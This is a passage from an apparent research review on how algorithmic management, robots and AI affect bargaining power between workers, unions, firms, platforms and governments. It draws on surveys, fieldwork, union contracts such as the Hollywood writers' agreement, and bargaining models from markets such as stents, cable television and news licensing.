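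Workers also cannot report software they don't know about. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 85 per cent of unionised workers said their employer monitored them, compared with 64 per cent of others. Unions are more common at large employers, which monitor more, but union members may also be better informed. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) finds that about 38 per cent of union members report contract terms on these tools, most commonly a duty to notify workers. A law that forced employers to disclose monitoring could thus raise its measured prevalence even if monitoring itself did not increase. Interviewing managers and workers at the same firm would show how much monitoring workers are unaware of.

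### Pace, discretion and speaking up

We can infer little about power from how common the software is unless it changes what workers can decide. The Joint Research Centre therefore also asked people whether they could choose the order, methods and speed of their work and take breaks when they wished. Automated direction (software that allocates hours or tasks or gives instructions) was associated with slightly less autonomy. The correlation was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in autonomy between workers.

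An average this weak can hide larger effects in particular jobs. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same survey to examine each practice separately. Software that controls how or how fast people work had the strongest association with reduced discretion and more intense work, and both outcomes tended to be worse when several practices were combined. Only 5 per cent of EU workers said that a device set their pace, so most people included in a headline figure for algorithmic management work with software that does something milder.

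Which practice looks most harmful also depends on the outcome measured. Eurofound finds that performance monitoring has the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Automated scheduling may slightly reduce the effects of strain in demanding jobs, though the statistical evidence is marginal.

One question in Hertel-Fernandez's survey bears more directly on bargaining, because workers who are afraid to raise a problem can hardly negotiate about it. It asked whether employers used monitoring to discourage people from speaking out, and 18 per cent of respondents thought theirs did. Among those who strongly agreed that their employer did this, 67 per cent said they had to work faster than was safe or healthy, compared with 14 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. The difference remained after adjusting for occupation, industry, employer size and other characteristics. But the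 same person answered both questions, and someone who resents their employer may answer both negatively, so outside records of injuries or work speed would be a better check.

The European survey's eight questions on algorithmic management do not cover whether workers can see the data about them or appeal a decision. Most of what researchers know about that comes from fieldwork.

### What fieldworkers saw

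Many of these studies use a framework from *Algorithms at Work*, a 2020 review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin. It builds on an older idea in sociology, that employers control workers by directing, evaluating and disciplining them. Algorithms direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what to do next. They evaluate workers by recording their behaviour and rating them, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. *Algorithms at Work* argues that this control is more comprehensive, faster, more interactive and more opaque than earlier kinds. It also describes how workers resist this control, alone and together.

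The European survey partly supports this scheme. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues looked for practices that tend to occur together and found two groups, direction and evaluation. Automatic rewards and the cancellation of shifts after low ratings, which Kellogg and her coauthors would call discipline, fell into the evaluation group. Apparently, the software that scores people in European workplaces often also rewards or punishes them.

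Hatim Rahman studied an online platform for skilled freelancers for over three years, using interviews, documents and his own observations as a registered user. During that time, the platform introduced a rating algorithm with secret criteria to distinguish better between freelancers. *The Invisible Cage* (2021) reports that freelancers knew the score affected their chances of work but could not work out how to improve it. Some experimented, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had dropped. Freelancers who turn down unfamiliar clients to protect their score have fewer clients to choose from, so a secret rating can weaken their outside options even if their score never drops.

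Karen Levy spent several years studying American long-haul truckers, whose employers were installing systems that sent location and driving data to the office. Drivers had known things that dispatchers did not, such as how bad the weather was or how tired they felt, and could use this to refuse or delay a trip. Levy found that dispatchers began to use the data to challenge drivers' accounts. Some firms also shared performance figures with coworkers and drivers' families to add social pressure. Drivers had often adjusted their paper logbooks, and some now looked for ways to trick or block the devices. This might gain a driver a few hours, but it did not give drivers a collective say in how firms used the data.

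The same limit appears in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), on how workers deal with surveillance. It describes workers sharing complaints and using technical tricks, and explains why working harder doesn't help if managers discipline anyone slower than average. Suppose three pickers handle 90, 100 and 110 items an hour. If the slowest speeds up to 100, the average rises from 100 to about 103, and two people are below it. Each of them can escape only by working faster, which raises the average for everyone, so lasting relief has to come from an agreement about the target.

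Lindsey Cameron's seven-year study of ride-hailing, *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), found that many drivers liked working under an algorithm. The algorithm broke the job into many small decisions, such as whether to accept a ride, which gave drivers a sense of choice. Some followed the app's suggestions and others manipulated the information they gave it, but both groups saw themselves as skilled and kept working enthusiastically in ways that served the company. A survey that asked these drivers about autonomy might get positive answers, even though the company alone decided which choices they had.

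For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers in India, along with 21 other people involved in the industry. The workers dealt with the app all day but believed that people at the company ultimately decided pay, incentives and who got orders. Kumar and Narayanan treat this largely as a misunderstanding, since algorithms make these decisions. But the workers were partly right, because managers choose what the algorithm rewards and can change it.

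The workers' main practical complaint was that nobody could correct mistakes. Chat support was the most-used feature of the apps, but it handled penalties, blocked accounts and missing pay poorly, and workers wanted a person to take over within a fixed time. Some penalties could cost a worker a week's income. Many had taken up gig work because they had no better option, so they could not easily quit over an unfair penalty. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are among India's millions of gig workers, but they suggest questions for a larger survey.

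Managers may not be able to help a worker challenge a decision either, if they don't know what the software based it on. In the OECD survey, 27 per cent of managers who used these tools said it was hard to follow the logic of the software's decisions, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one.

### Turning observations into indicators

Interviews and field notes are hard to compare across hundreds of workplaces. Researchers can make them comparable by asking the same factual questions everywhere and scoring the answers by fixed rules. A simple scheme might look like this:

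| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can override the software? | Nobody the worker can reach | A manager, with approval from above | The supervisor on shift |
| What can the worker see? | Nothing | Her own score | Her score, the data behind it and the rules |
| How can she appeal? | Chatbot only | To a person, with no deadline | To a person who can reverse the decision, by a deadline |

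Two people should score each workplace separately, to check that the rules are clear enough. Because they would sometimes agree by luck, researchers usually report agreement beyond chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the scorers agree on 85 of 100 workplaces and would have agreed on 50 by chance, the result is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. A much lower number would mean that the scores depend as much on who did the scoring as on the workplaces.

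The three scores are more useful separately than as a total. A courier who can see every detail of a wrong penalty but has nobody to complain to would get the same total as one who sees nothing but can have the penalty cancelled the same day, though the second is surely better off.

Written procedures may also differ from practice. Nearly 90 per cent of the managers surveyed by the OECD said that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, but this does not show that a worker has ever won a complaint. Researchers should therefore also collect the number of appeals, the share that succeed and how long they take. The first two figures are ambiguous. Workers may file few appeals because the software makes few mistakes or because they expect to lose, and a high success rate may reflect a fair process or software that makes many mistakes. The time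 taken is easier to interpret. A driver who cannot work while the company reviews a blocked account loses income every day, whereas the company can usually send another driver, so a slow appeal favours the company even if it eventually admits the mistake.

### Does less autonomy mean less bargaining power?

The truckers Levy studied lost both freedom to make choices and influence over the terms of their work. Once dispatchers could check their location and speed, drivers found it harder to refuse a trip. The drivers Cameron studied, by contrast, felt free to make many choices even though they had little influence over the terms.

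Monitoring can also work in a worker's favour. In *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and David Schönholzer studied minibuses in Kenya. A driver there typically pays the vehicle's owner a fixed target each day and keeps the rest of the fares. If he brings back less, the owner cannot tell whether passengers were scarce, the driver was idle, or he pocketed the money. The researchers fitted tracking devices to minibuses and randomly chose which owners could see the data through an app.

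Owners who could see the tracker's data lowered the target. Their drivers worked longer and did less damage to the vehicles, and the owners' profits rose. There was also some evidence that the drivers benefited. The tracker took away some of their freedom, but it let them show that they had put in the hours, so owners had less need to protect themselves with a high target. If a driver has 4,000 shillings left after fuel and the target drops from 3,000 to 2,800, he keeps 1,200 instead of 1,000. But because the drivers also worked longer days, those who earned more per day may not have earned more per hour.

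A study that measured only autonomy would have recorded a loss. The Kenyan drivers may have done well because they kept all revenue above the target, so their extra effort earned them money directly. The truckers' data went to an employer who could use them to press for more work without automatically rewarding the driver. Those data could also support a claim for unpaid waiting time, as Bivens and Zipperer noted, but only if drivers had access to them and someone was obliged to act on them.

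The European survey shows little sign that workers accept less autonomy in exchange for better pay. Workers under automated direction or evaluation tended to earn slightly less than others, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.05. But these workers also differ from the others in occupation and country, so the correlations do not show how the software affected pay. To find out, researchers would have to track pay, hours and discretion together in the same workplaces, starting before the software arrived.

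## Unions and collective agreements as evidence

Collective bargaining leaves more evidence than most pay negotiations, which leave no record except the wage. American unions have to report their membership to the Department of Labor, government agencies count strikes, and contracts record what the two sides agreed. Membership is a rough measure of what sociologists call associational power. Contract clauses, and the legal rights that some countries give elected worker representatives, are forms of institutional power.

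Strikes are the hardest of these records to interpret. A union may get its terms without striking if everyone expects it to win, and is unlikely to strike if everyone expects it to lose. Bargaining power can therefore shift a lot while the number of strikes stays the same.

Technology may weaken unions, for example by eliminating their members' jobs, but unions may also influence which technology employers buy. A simple comparison of automation with union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, mixes the two effects.

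### Computers, unions and the labour share

The sociologist Tali Kristal argued in *The Capitalist Machine* (2013) that computers reduced American workers' share of income mainly by weakening their unions. She used data on 43 private industries outside farming and 451 manufacturing industries from 1969 to 2007, according to the American Sociological Association's summary, *Labor union decline, not computerization, main cause of rising corporate profits* (2013). Workers' share of private-sector income fell by six percentage points between 1979 and 2007. It fell a lot in construction, manufacturing and transport, where unions had been strong, but held steady or rose in trade, finance and services, where they had not. Kristal reasons that computers cannot have been the main direct cause of the decline, because they spread through all these industries.

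In manufacturing, a drop of 20 percentage points in union density between 1978 and 2002 went with a drop of 8.4 points in the labour share, according to CEPR (2013), a Washington research institute. The effect of computers then has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on union density × effect of density on the labour share)

Kristal found that much of the effect of computers on the labour share was indirect, through lower union density, and that the direct effect was fairly small. Each point of union density is associated with 0.42 points of labour share, so if computers lowered density by 5 points, the labour share would fall indirectly by 2.1 points.

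This split is correct only if nothing else moved both density and the labour share. Imports could have lowered both by closing unionised factories where the labour share was high. Kristal accounted for imports from poorer countries and found that they and rising unemployment had also lowered the labour share. Computers also do different things in different industries, which weakens the comparison between them. In a factory they can run machine tools in place of machinists, while in a bank they may make analysts more productive. A stable labour share in finance therefore doesn't rule out a direct effect of computers in manufacturing.

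In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield list several rival explanations, including globalisation and the market power of large firms. The labour share also fell in countries whose unions fared very differently from American ones, which weakens the case that union decline is the main cause everywhere.

Kristal's *Computerization and the Decline of American Unions* (2019) attributes about a quarter of the fall in union density within industries between 1973 and 2002 to computerisation, partly because employers needed different skills and partly because resistance to unions grew. The evidence for resistance is official records of unfair labour practices and of votes to remove a union. These records reflect contests over power more directly than the labour share does, although the number of recorded violations also depends on how many workers dare to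 complain.

### Do robots weaken unions?

*Unions and robots* (Balcázar 2022) compared American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. Because unions might delay robots or provoke employers into buying them, the paper used the robot-exposure design described earlier. That design predicts robot exposure from European robot use and old industry patterns, neither of which could be a response to what American unions were doing in 2004.

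One more robot per thousand workers each year reduced private-sector union membership by 2.6 per cent, or about 700 people. It also reduced the number of workers in collective bargaining by 139, but had no detectable effect on strikes. Public-sector unions, whose members do few tasks that robots could take over, did not shrink. This makes a general turn against unions in the exposed districts a less likely explanation for the decline, but it does not rule out a slump in manufacturing, which would also have spared public employees.

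Balcázar argues that robots gave workers less reason to join unions, because robots make skilled workers more productive and those workers then lose more when a union evens out pay. In support, he finds that the share of workers in unions fell by 0.07 percentage points, and fell more where the workforce had become more educated.

Balcázar's way of calculating that share weakens this argument. He lacks good figures for the number of workers in each district, so he divides a district's union members by the number of workers in the whole state. Suppose a district has 20,000 members among its 100,000 workers, in a state with a million workers. If robots eliminate a tenth of the district's jobs, union and non-union alike, 18,000 of the remaining 90,000 workers are members, which is still 20 per cent. But as a share of the state's workers, membership falls from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent, even though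 nobody who kept a job has left the union. Balcázar also tried to remove the part of the effect that came through lost employment and reports that an effect remained, but total employment is a poor guide to jobs in unionised plants.

European evidence suggests that job losses reduce union density more than declining interest in joining does. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated union density by region and industry in 15 countries from 2002 to 2018. They used a survey to estimate how likely people were to be union members given characteristics such as age, education and occupation, then used censuses to count how many people of each type lived in each region. Density fell in regions with more exposure to robots because employment moved from unionised industries to others. They found no clear evidence that density fell within the industries that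 adopted robots.

If half the workers in car plants and a tenth of those in services are union members, a region with equal numbers of both has a union density of 30 per cent. If car plants shrink to 30 per cent of employment, density falls to 22 per cent even though the membership rate in each industry is unchanged. The remaining car workers may have lost little of their collective strength. Workers elsewhere in the region could still lose out, because some non-union employers pay more to discourage staff from organising and may have less reason to do so as unions shrink.

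The method may understate changes within industries. Where the survey reached few people of a given type, this kind of model pulls the estimate towards the average for similar people, which can hide a local decline.

### Do organised workers keep robots out?

In economic theory, unions can either encourage or discourage automation. A union that raises wages makes machines more attractive to the employer. But a union can also discourage investment by claiming part of the return after the employer has paid for the machine, which economists call the hold-up problem. If a robot costs $100,000 and would bring in $120,000, an employer who expects workers to win $30,000 of that will not buy it.

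Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, found little sign of hold-up in a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and more likely to use AI software to analyse data. Neither past strikes nor representatives' influence over dismissals explained the link. Representatives' influence over training, work organisation and working hours seemed to account for much of it, which suggests that they may help a workplace adapt to robots.

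Causation could also run the other way, if workers elect representatives because they expect robots. Belloc and colleagues therefore used wage agreements negotiated above the workplace level as an outside influence on whether a workplace had representatives. This method works only if such agreements affect robot use solely through representation, but they also affect wages, and high wages are a reason to automate. Belloc and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and do not claim to have shown causation.

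In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) had better data for this purpose because they could follow individual German workers before and after robots first arrived at their plant. German works councils can veto dismissals unless a labour court overrules them, and they have a say over working hours and monitoring. They cannot negotiate wages directly, but they can influence which pay group a worker is placed in.

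The researchers compared workers at plants that first adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in the same industry and occupation at other plants. They did this separately for plants with and without a works council, then took the difference between the two results. This removes any constant advantage of working at a plant with a council, but plants with councils might have handled robots differently even without one. They tend to be much larger, for example. Works councils covered 89 per cent of workers at plants with more than 500 employees, but only 9 per cent at those with 5 to 50.

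Works councils did not hinder adoption. When plants adopted robots, production workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to stay, but only at plants with a council. Around the same time, the gap between plants with and without councils in the share of workers receiving training widened from about 5 to 15 percentage points. Productivity then grew faster at plants with councils, which bought better robots rather than more of them. One explanation is that an employer who must keep its staff will automate only if the robot adds a lot to output, not if it just saves a little on wages.

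Plants kept hard-to-replace workers at similar rates with or without a council. The legal rights mattered where workers were easy to replace, so they seem to have protected those with little bargaining power of their own. Councils also raised the wages of older and routine workers by about 3.5 per cent relative to plants without one, mostly by preventing pay cuts. Arnoud found that in the United States the threat of automation hurt workers more in unionised labour markets. This result may differ because American unions lack such rights over dismissals.

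Protecting existing staff can make it harder for other people to find work. *Unions and Automation Risk* finds that automation can lead plants to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel this effect. A study that tracked only existing staff would miss this lost hiring.

### Turning contract text into data

Union contracts could show what workers have won in bargaining over AI more directly than robot counts can. To find the relevant clauses, a researcher has to search for more than "artificial intelligence", because older contracts may cover the same software under "technological change", "electronic monitoring" or "GPS".

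Suppose a keyword search of 1,000 contracts flags 200, and a reader confirms that 150 of them cover AI or automated management. The reader then checks a random 100 of the 800 unflagged contracts and finds 5 more, which implies the search missed about 40 in all. The best estimate is therefore 190 contracts. Without the second check, a rise in the number of AI clauses found could mean only that negotiators had begun to use the word "AI".

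The next step is to record what each clause requires.

| Clause | What it gives workers | What to check in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to prepare or object | How many days, and before or after the purchase? |
| Consultation | A chance to influence the plan | Must the employer reach agreement, or only listen? |
| Veto | Power to stop a use | Which uses, and who settles a dispute? |
| Pay protection | The same pay if AI takes over tasks | Does it cover new recruits? |
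| Limits on surveillance | Less data for managers to use against them | Can managers use the data for discipline? |

As with the fieldwork scores, two people should code each contract, and the codes should stay separate instead of forming a total.

The choice of contracts matters just as much. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory of American technology clauses is useful for designing a coding scheme, but it is a collection of examples, not a random sample. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), the president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, says that it has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many of the guild's contracts lack such terms.

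A missing clause doesn't always mean the union is weak. A German contract may omit monitoring because works councils already have legal rights over it. British unions have less legal support. In *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, their federation, the TUC, asks the government to extend statutory bargaining to new technology and AI.

### What union members know about their contracts

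Researchers can also ask union members what their contracts contain. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez did this for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in early 2025, with a YouGov survey of 1,634 American union members. Thirty-eight per cent reported a clause on automated management or surveillance, and 42 per cent did not know whether they had one. Even if everyone else answered correctly, the true figure could be anywhere from 38 to 80 per cent.

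Only 23 per cent of members reported a right to notice, and 12 per cent a right to correct the data collected about them. Of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 per cent reported a clause, compared with 36 per cent of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025. If unions had begun to negotiate over AI after ChatGPT, one would expect clauses to be more common in the newer contracts. Old clauses on cameras and vehicle tracking or faulty memory could explain the difference, and only 158 people had the older contracts. Comparing members' answers with the text of their contracts would help to identify the cause.

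Members who reported a clause were more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work. The difference was about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, after adjusting for job and personal characteristics such as sector, union and education. Rights to be notified and to correct data were associated with a greater sense of influence, but limits on data collection and the right to dispute decisions were not. A limit on surveillance may protect people without their noticing, so a sense of influence is a poor measure of a clause's value. People who feel listened to may also be more likely to assume that their contract protects them.

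### The Hollywood writers' agreement

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 dispute with the Hollywood studios is unusually informative because the guild published both sides' positions when the strike began. The guild had asked for rules against using AI to write scripts or as source material, and against training AI on its members' work. The studios had rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

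After 148 days on strike, the writers won most of the limits they wanted on studios' use of AI. Under the agreement, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot generate a rough draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to a writer and cannot require writers to use AI. The guild did not win a ban on using writers' work to train AI and only reserved the right to object.

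In the coding scheme above, the contract contains notice, consultation, pay protection and a limited veto. Comparing it with the opening positions provides evidence, absent from the final text, that the studios gave way under pressure. The guild valued its full list of demands at $429 million a year, the studios' offer before the strike at $86 million, and the final deal at $233 million, so the studios moved about 43 per cent of the way towards the writers. This percentage isn't a bargaining weight, because both sides choose their opening positions tactically and the figures leave out what the strike cost them.

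The clause also does not show how much the studios gave up. If the studios doubted that the AI of 2023 could write a usable script, they conceded little at the time, though the concession would grow as the models improved. The writers may also have accepted less money in return for it. The clause protects the terms of a writing job but does not guarantee that the job exists, and television writing work shrank sharply after the strike as studios ordered fewer series.

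AI clauses may be hard to enforce, since a writer may be unable to tell that a studio executive's notes came from a chatbot. Grievances and arbitration rulings would show whether workers can use these clauses. Axios reports that unionised journalists at Politico forced management into arbitration over the newsroom's use of AI.

### Strength or alarm

Few American workers have a contract in which such a clause could appear. Union members made up 10 per cent of wage and salary workers in 2025, or 14.7 million people, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Even among members, clauses do not seem to be more common where workers need them more. Across the nine industries that Hertel-Fernandez could compare, fewer union members, if anything, reported a clause in the industries where workers reported the most automated management.

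A new AI clause can mean that a union was strong enough to win it, or that its members were frightened enough to give up something else for it. In the Equitable Growth survey, members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause, but unions with frightened members prepare for strikes too. To tell the difference, researchers would need the union's opening demands, as in Hollywood, and the pay rises it accepted. A union that wins an AI clause along with its usual raise has probably shown strength, while one that accepts a much smaller raise has given up pay for the clause.

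Contract expiry dates offer a way to study whether AI clauses affect pay and staffing. Negotiators set many of these dates years before ChatGPT was released, so it was largely chance whether a union renewed its contract shortly before the release or shortly after. Researchers could compare the AI clauses in the two groups' contracts, then compare pay and staffing until the earlier group bargained again. If the unions that renewed after the release won more clauses but their members' pay and jobs changed no differently, the clauses would have added little to the power those unions already had.

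## Bargaining among firms, platforms and governments

When a hospital buys an AI system or a state tries to attract a data-centre developer, the two sides usually keep most of the terms secret. A government may also negotiate only a handful of such deals in a decade, whereas economists who study pay have millions of wage records. There is therefore much less evidence on whether AI has shifted bargaining power between organisations than on how it has affected workers' bargaining power, and the most developed methods come from other markets, such as medical devices and cable television.

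### Working backwards from a price

Economists can apply the Nash rule to companies by estimating what each side would earn with and without the deal, adding the two gains to get the surplus, and finding the bargaining weight that reproduces the agreed price.

Suppose an insurer would make $10 million a year with a supplier's AI model, before paying for it. With the next best model, it would make $7 million after paying for that model. Serving the insurer costs the supplier $1 million a year. Both gain from a deal at any price between $1 million and $3 million, so the surplus is $2 million. If they agree on $1.5 million, the supplier gets $500,000, or a quarter of the surplus.

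The insurer either has the contract or doesn't, so nobody can observe its profit both with and without it. Grennan (2011), in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, estimated the unobserved profit for coronary stents, the small metal tubes that hold open a blocked artery. A market research firm had collected the prices and quantities of every stent bought by 96 American hospitals from 2004 to mid-2007. In September 2005, one of the best-selling models cost $2,508 on average, but some hospitals paid $2,100 and others $3,280.

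Grennan first modelled how doctors choose between stents. Contracts fix prices, often for a year, while doctors' preferences change from month to month, so he could estimate how much price matters to them by comparing their choices before and after a new contract. From these choices he calculated what a hospital would lose if it had no contract with a particular manufacturer and its doctors had to use a rival stent or another treatment, assuming that the rivals' prices stayed the same.

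The second part of the model links that loss to the price:

price = manufacturer's cost + manufacturer's bargaining weight × added value

The surplus from the contract is the stent's added value, and the cost is the price that would remain if the stent added nothing. If prices rise by 30 cents for each dollar of added value, the manufacturer's bargaining weight is 0.3. The full version also allows for doctors using fewer stents when the price rises. For the best-selling stent, the estimated cost was about $1,100 and the added value about $4,300, so at the average price the manufacturer kept about a third of the added value. Across all deals, the manufacturers' average weight was 0.33, with a range from 0.08 to 0.71.

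Grennan also tried the simpler assumption that manufacturers set prices and hospitals either accept or refuse them. That assumption fits the data only if the cost of making a stent is negative, below −$2,000. Either hospitals do bargain, or the model underestimates how strongly doctors respond to price.

### Skill, or whatever the model leaves out

*Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (Grennan, 2014) used the same data and attributed 79 per cent of the variation in what hospitals paid for the same stent to differences in bargaining weight, and the rest to differences in how much the stent was worth to each hospital. But the model attributes every price difference it cannot otherwise explain to bargaining weight, and Grennan concedes that the weight could be "a measure of our ignorance".

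He has some evidence that the results were not just luck. The identities of the hospital and the manufacturer explain 29 per cent of the variation in their relative bargaining weights, and the particular pairing explains 65 per cent. Hospitals' position also improved by roughly a fifth between 2004 and 2007, which he thinks reflects learning. However, a lasting difference missing from the data, such as a manufacturer's free training for one hospital's staff, would look the same as lasting skill. A hospital whose administrators care more about price than its doctors do would also look like a better bargainer.

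Economists can use a fitted model to simulate rules that nobody has tried. Grennan found that making manufacturers charge every hospital the same price would tend to hurt hospitals. A manufacturer can now offer a discount to a hospital whose doctors prefer a rival's stent. Under a single price, it would lose revenue by giving the same discount to hospitals that are already loyal, so it would have less reason to compete. To avoid paying more, a buying group of all the hospitals would need a better bargaining weight than 70 per cent of them have individually. A law that led AI suppliers to charge all their customers the same price could hurt those customers in the same way, if they differ as much in which model suits them.

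Researchers can sometimes study bargaining without data on individual contracts. Crawford and Yurukoglu (2012), in *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets*, estimated a model of bargaining between channels and cable companies from viewing figures, subscriptions, prices and the cable companies' costs. They then simulated a rule requiring cable companies to sell channels singly. The model predicted that the fees cable companies negotiate with channels would rise by 103 per cent, offsetting viewers' gains from buying only the channels they wanted. Holding those fees fixed would have overstated the benefit to viewers.

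### AI suppliers and their customers

To apply these bargaining models to AI, a researcher would need data on the prices customers pay after discounts and free credits, how much they use each AI model, and what each model costs the supplier to run. Small customers mostly pay a posted price, so there is no negotiation to study. Some cloud companies also invest in the AI developers they sell computing to, so a low price in one contract may compensate for terms in another.

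The customer's next best model is the hardest thing to measure, because it can change several times during a contract. Suppose a cheap rival raises the insurer's fallback from $7 million to $7.6 million:

| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's profit with the supplier's model, before paying for it | 10 | 10 |
| Insurer's profit with the next best model | 7 | 7.6 |
| Supplier's cost | 1 | 1 |
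| Surplus | 2 | 1.4 |
| Price | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Supplier's share of the surplus | 25% | 25% |

The price falls by 10 per cent, although the supplier's bargaining weight is the same. A researcher who didn't know about the rival would still calculate a surplus of $2 million and report that the supplier's weight had dropped to 17.5 per cent. This mistake was less of a risk with stents, because no new drug-coated model appeared between March 2004 and the end of the data.

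### Publishers and the cost of no deal

Publishers that license text to AI companies face a further complication, because a company may be able to use the text without a deal and defend itself in court. Suppose an archive is worth $30 million to a company that thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit and paying $50 million, so its expected payout is $10 million before legal costs. If the publisher agrees about the odds and a trial would cost each side $2 million, the publisher will accept anything above $8 million and the company will pay up to $12 million.

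The price will therefore be about $10 million whatever the archive is worth and however well either side negotiates. If a court ruling in another case raises the publisher's chance of winning to 50 per cent, the price rises to about $25 million. An economist who saw only the two prices might wrongly attribute the increase to better bargaining by publishers or to AI companies valuing text more.

Most public information on news publishers' licences with AI companies consists of headline sums. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's licence with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. That total covers several newspapers and more than one use of their articles. It is weak evidence about bargaining power without an estimate of what either company would have earned if the talks had failed.

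Australia's news bargaining code is better evidence because the law deliberately changed what happens when platforms and publishers fail to agree. Before 2021, Google and Facebook could refuse to pay for news and continue to link to it. Under the code, the Treasurer can designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news publishers. If they can't agree, a panel chooses between the two sides' final offers. A platform that expects the panel to award A$10 million has a reason to settle for something close to that.

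Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, and restored it when the government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Google and Facebook then signed more than 30 deals with publishers, according to the Australian Treasury's 2022 review. Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator that designed the code, estimated that the deals were worth about A$200 million a year. The threat of designation seems to have been enough to secure them, since at the time of the review the government had not designated either company and no panel had set a price.

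The A$200 million is not all due to the code, since Google was starting to pay publishers in other countries at about the same time. The gain also depended on the platforms wanting to carry news. When Canada passed a similar law, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta, Facebook's owner, began blocking news in August 2023. Meta also announced in 2024 that it would not renew its Australian deals. A law can make it expensive to carry news without paying, but it gives publishers little leverage over a platform that is willing to drop news. An AI company could likewise stop showing a publisher's latest articles, though removing old ones from a model it has already trained would be much harder.

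### What governments give to attract companies

Governments compete for factories and data centres with subsidies and tax breaks. Suppose one state values a new plant at $200 million and another values it at $150 million, and the company would be equally profitable in both. The second state drops out when bidding reaches about $150 million, so the first pays that amount and keeps a benefit of $50 million. If a third state that values the plant at $190 million also bids, the subsidy rises to $190 million and the winner keeps only $10 million.

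When states compete for a plant, the winning subsidy depends on how much the runner-up wanted it, but losing bids are rarely public. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, modelled American subsidy competition as an auction and used the winning subsidies to infer what states were willing to pay. Slattery estimates that bidding raised the combined benefit to companies and states, because some companies moved to places that valued them more, but that companies captured the gain.

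Tax breaks for data centres are harder to interpret because many American states offer them by law to any company that qualifies. Virginia's sales-tax exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. In 2019 the commission had estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. If that still held in 2023, about $93 million went to projects that would have come anyway. The state could have given up much more revenue than it needed to, since a smaller exemption might have attracted many of the other projects. This excess might also have grown since 2019, because developers now compete for sites with enough electricity. That competition should strengthen the bargaining position of places with spare power, whether or not their tax laws reflect it.

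### Dependence on a supplier

A government that buys AI can be the weaker side in bargaining if it relies on one supplier. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of suppliers' shares of spending. Shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent give 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, on a scale where 1 means a single supplier. Public contract records make this fairly easy to calculate, although they often name a reseller rather than the company whose model the agency uses.

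Concentration is a poor guide to bargaining power unless switching costs are also known. If moving to an equally good rival would cost an agency $600,000 in new software, testing and training, its supplier can charge up to $200,000 a year more than the rival over a three-year contract before the agency gains by leaving. An agency that buys everything from one company but could leave within a week is in a better position than one that divides its spending among three companies it cannot replace. The number of customers who switch is not enough to measure switching costs, because people also stay with suppliers they like. Researchers need quotes for the cost of moving, or records of what past moves cost.

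### When voters are also customers

Political scientists distinguish two sources of companies' influence over governments. One is lobbying, donations and personal contacts. The other is companies' place in the economy, because officials worry that a company will invest elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, add a third source for large platforms, which is the support of consumers. Consumers rely on these services every day, so a politician who threatens a platform risks annoying millions of voters. Their support weakens when they start to think of themselves as citizens with something to lose, for example after a privacy scandal.

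Uber's history in New York fits both halves of the argument. In 2015 the company helped defeat a proposed limit on its fleet, partly by adding a mock option to its app that showed passengers the long waits Uber predicted under the limit. Three years later the city stopped issuing most new licences anyway.

Researchers usually test such accounts with interviews, internal documents and comparisons of similar disputes. These methods can show why a government changed its mind in one case, but not how much power a platform has on average. A count of defeated bills would understate a company's power if the company is so powerful that nobody proposes a bill it would dislike. Lobbying spending may overstate it, because a company may spend most when it is in trouble. For AI companies with very large numbers of users, a useful record would show what officials proposed before the company objected, what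 the company threatened, and what officials finally adopted.

### Chinese models as an outside option for American firms

An American company that can run a good Chinese model cheaply has less to lose by refusing an American supplier's price. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated the use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that American businesses are adopting these models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, also finds that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors.

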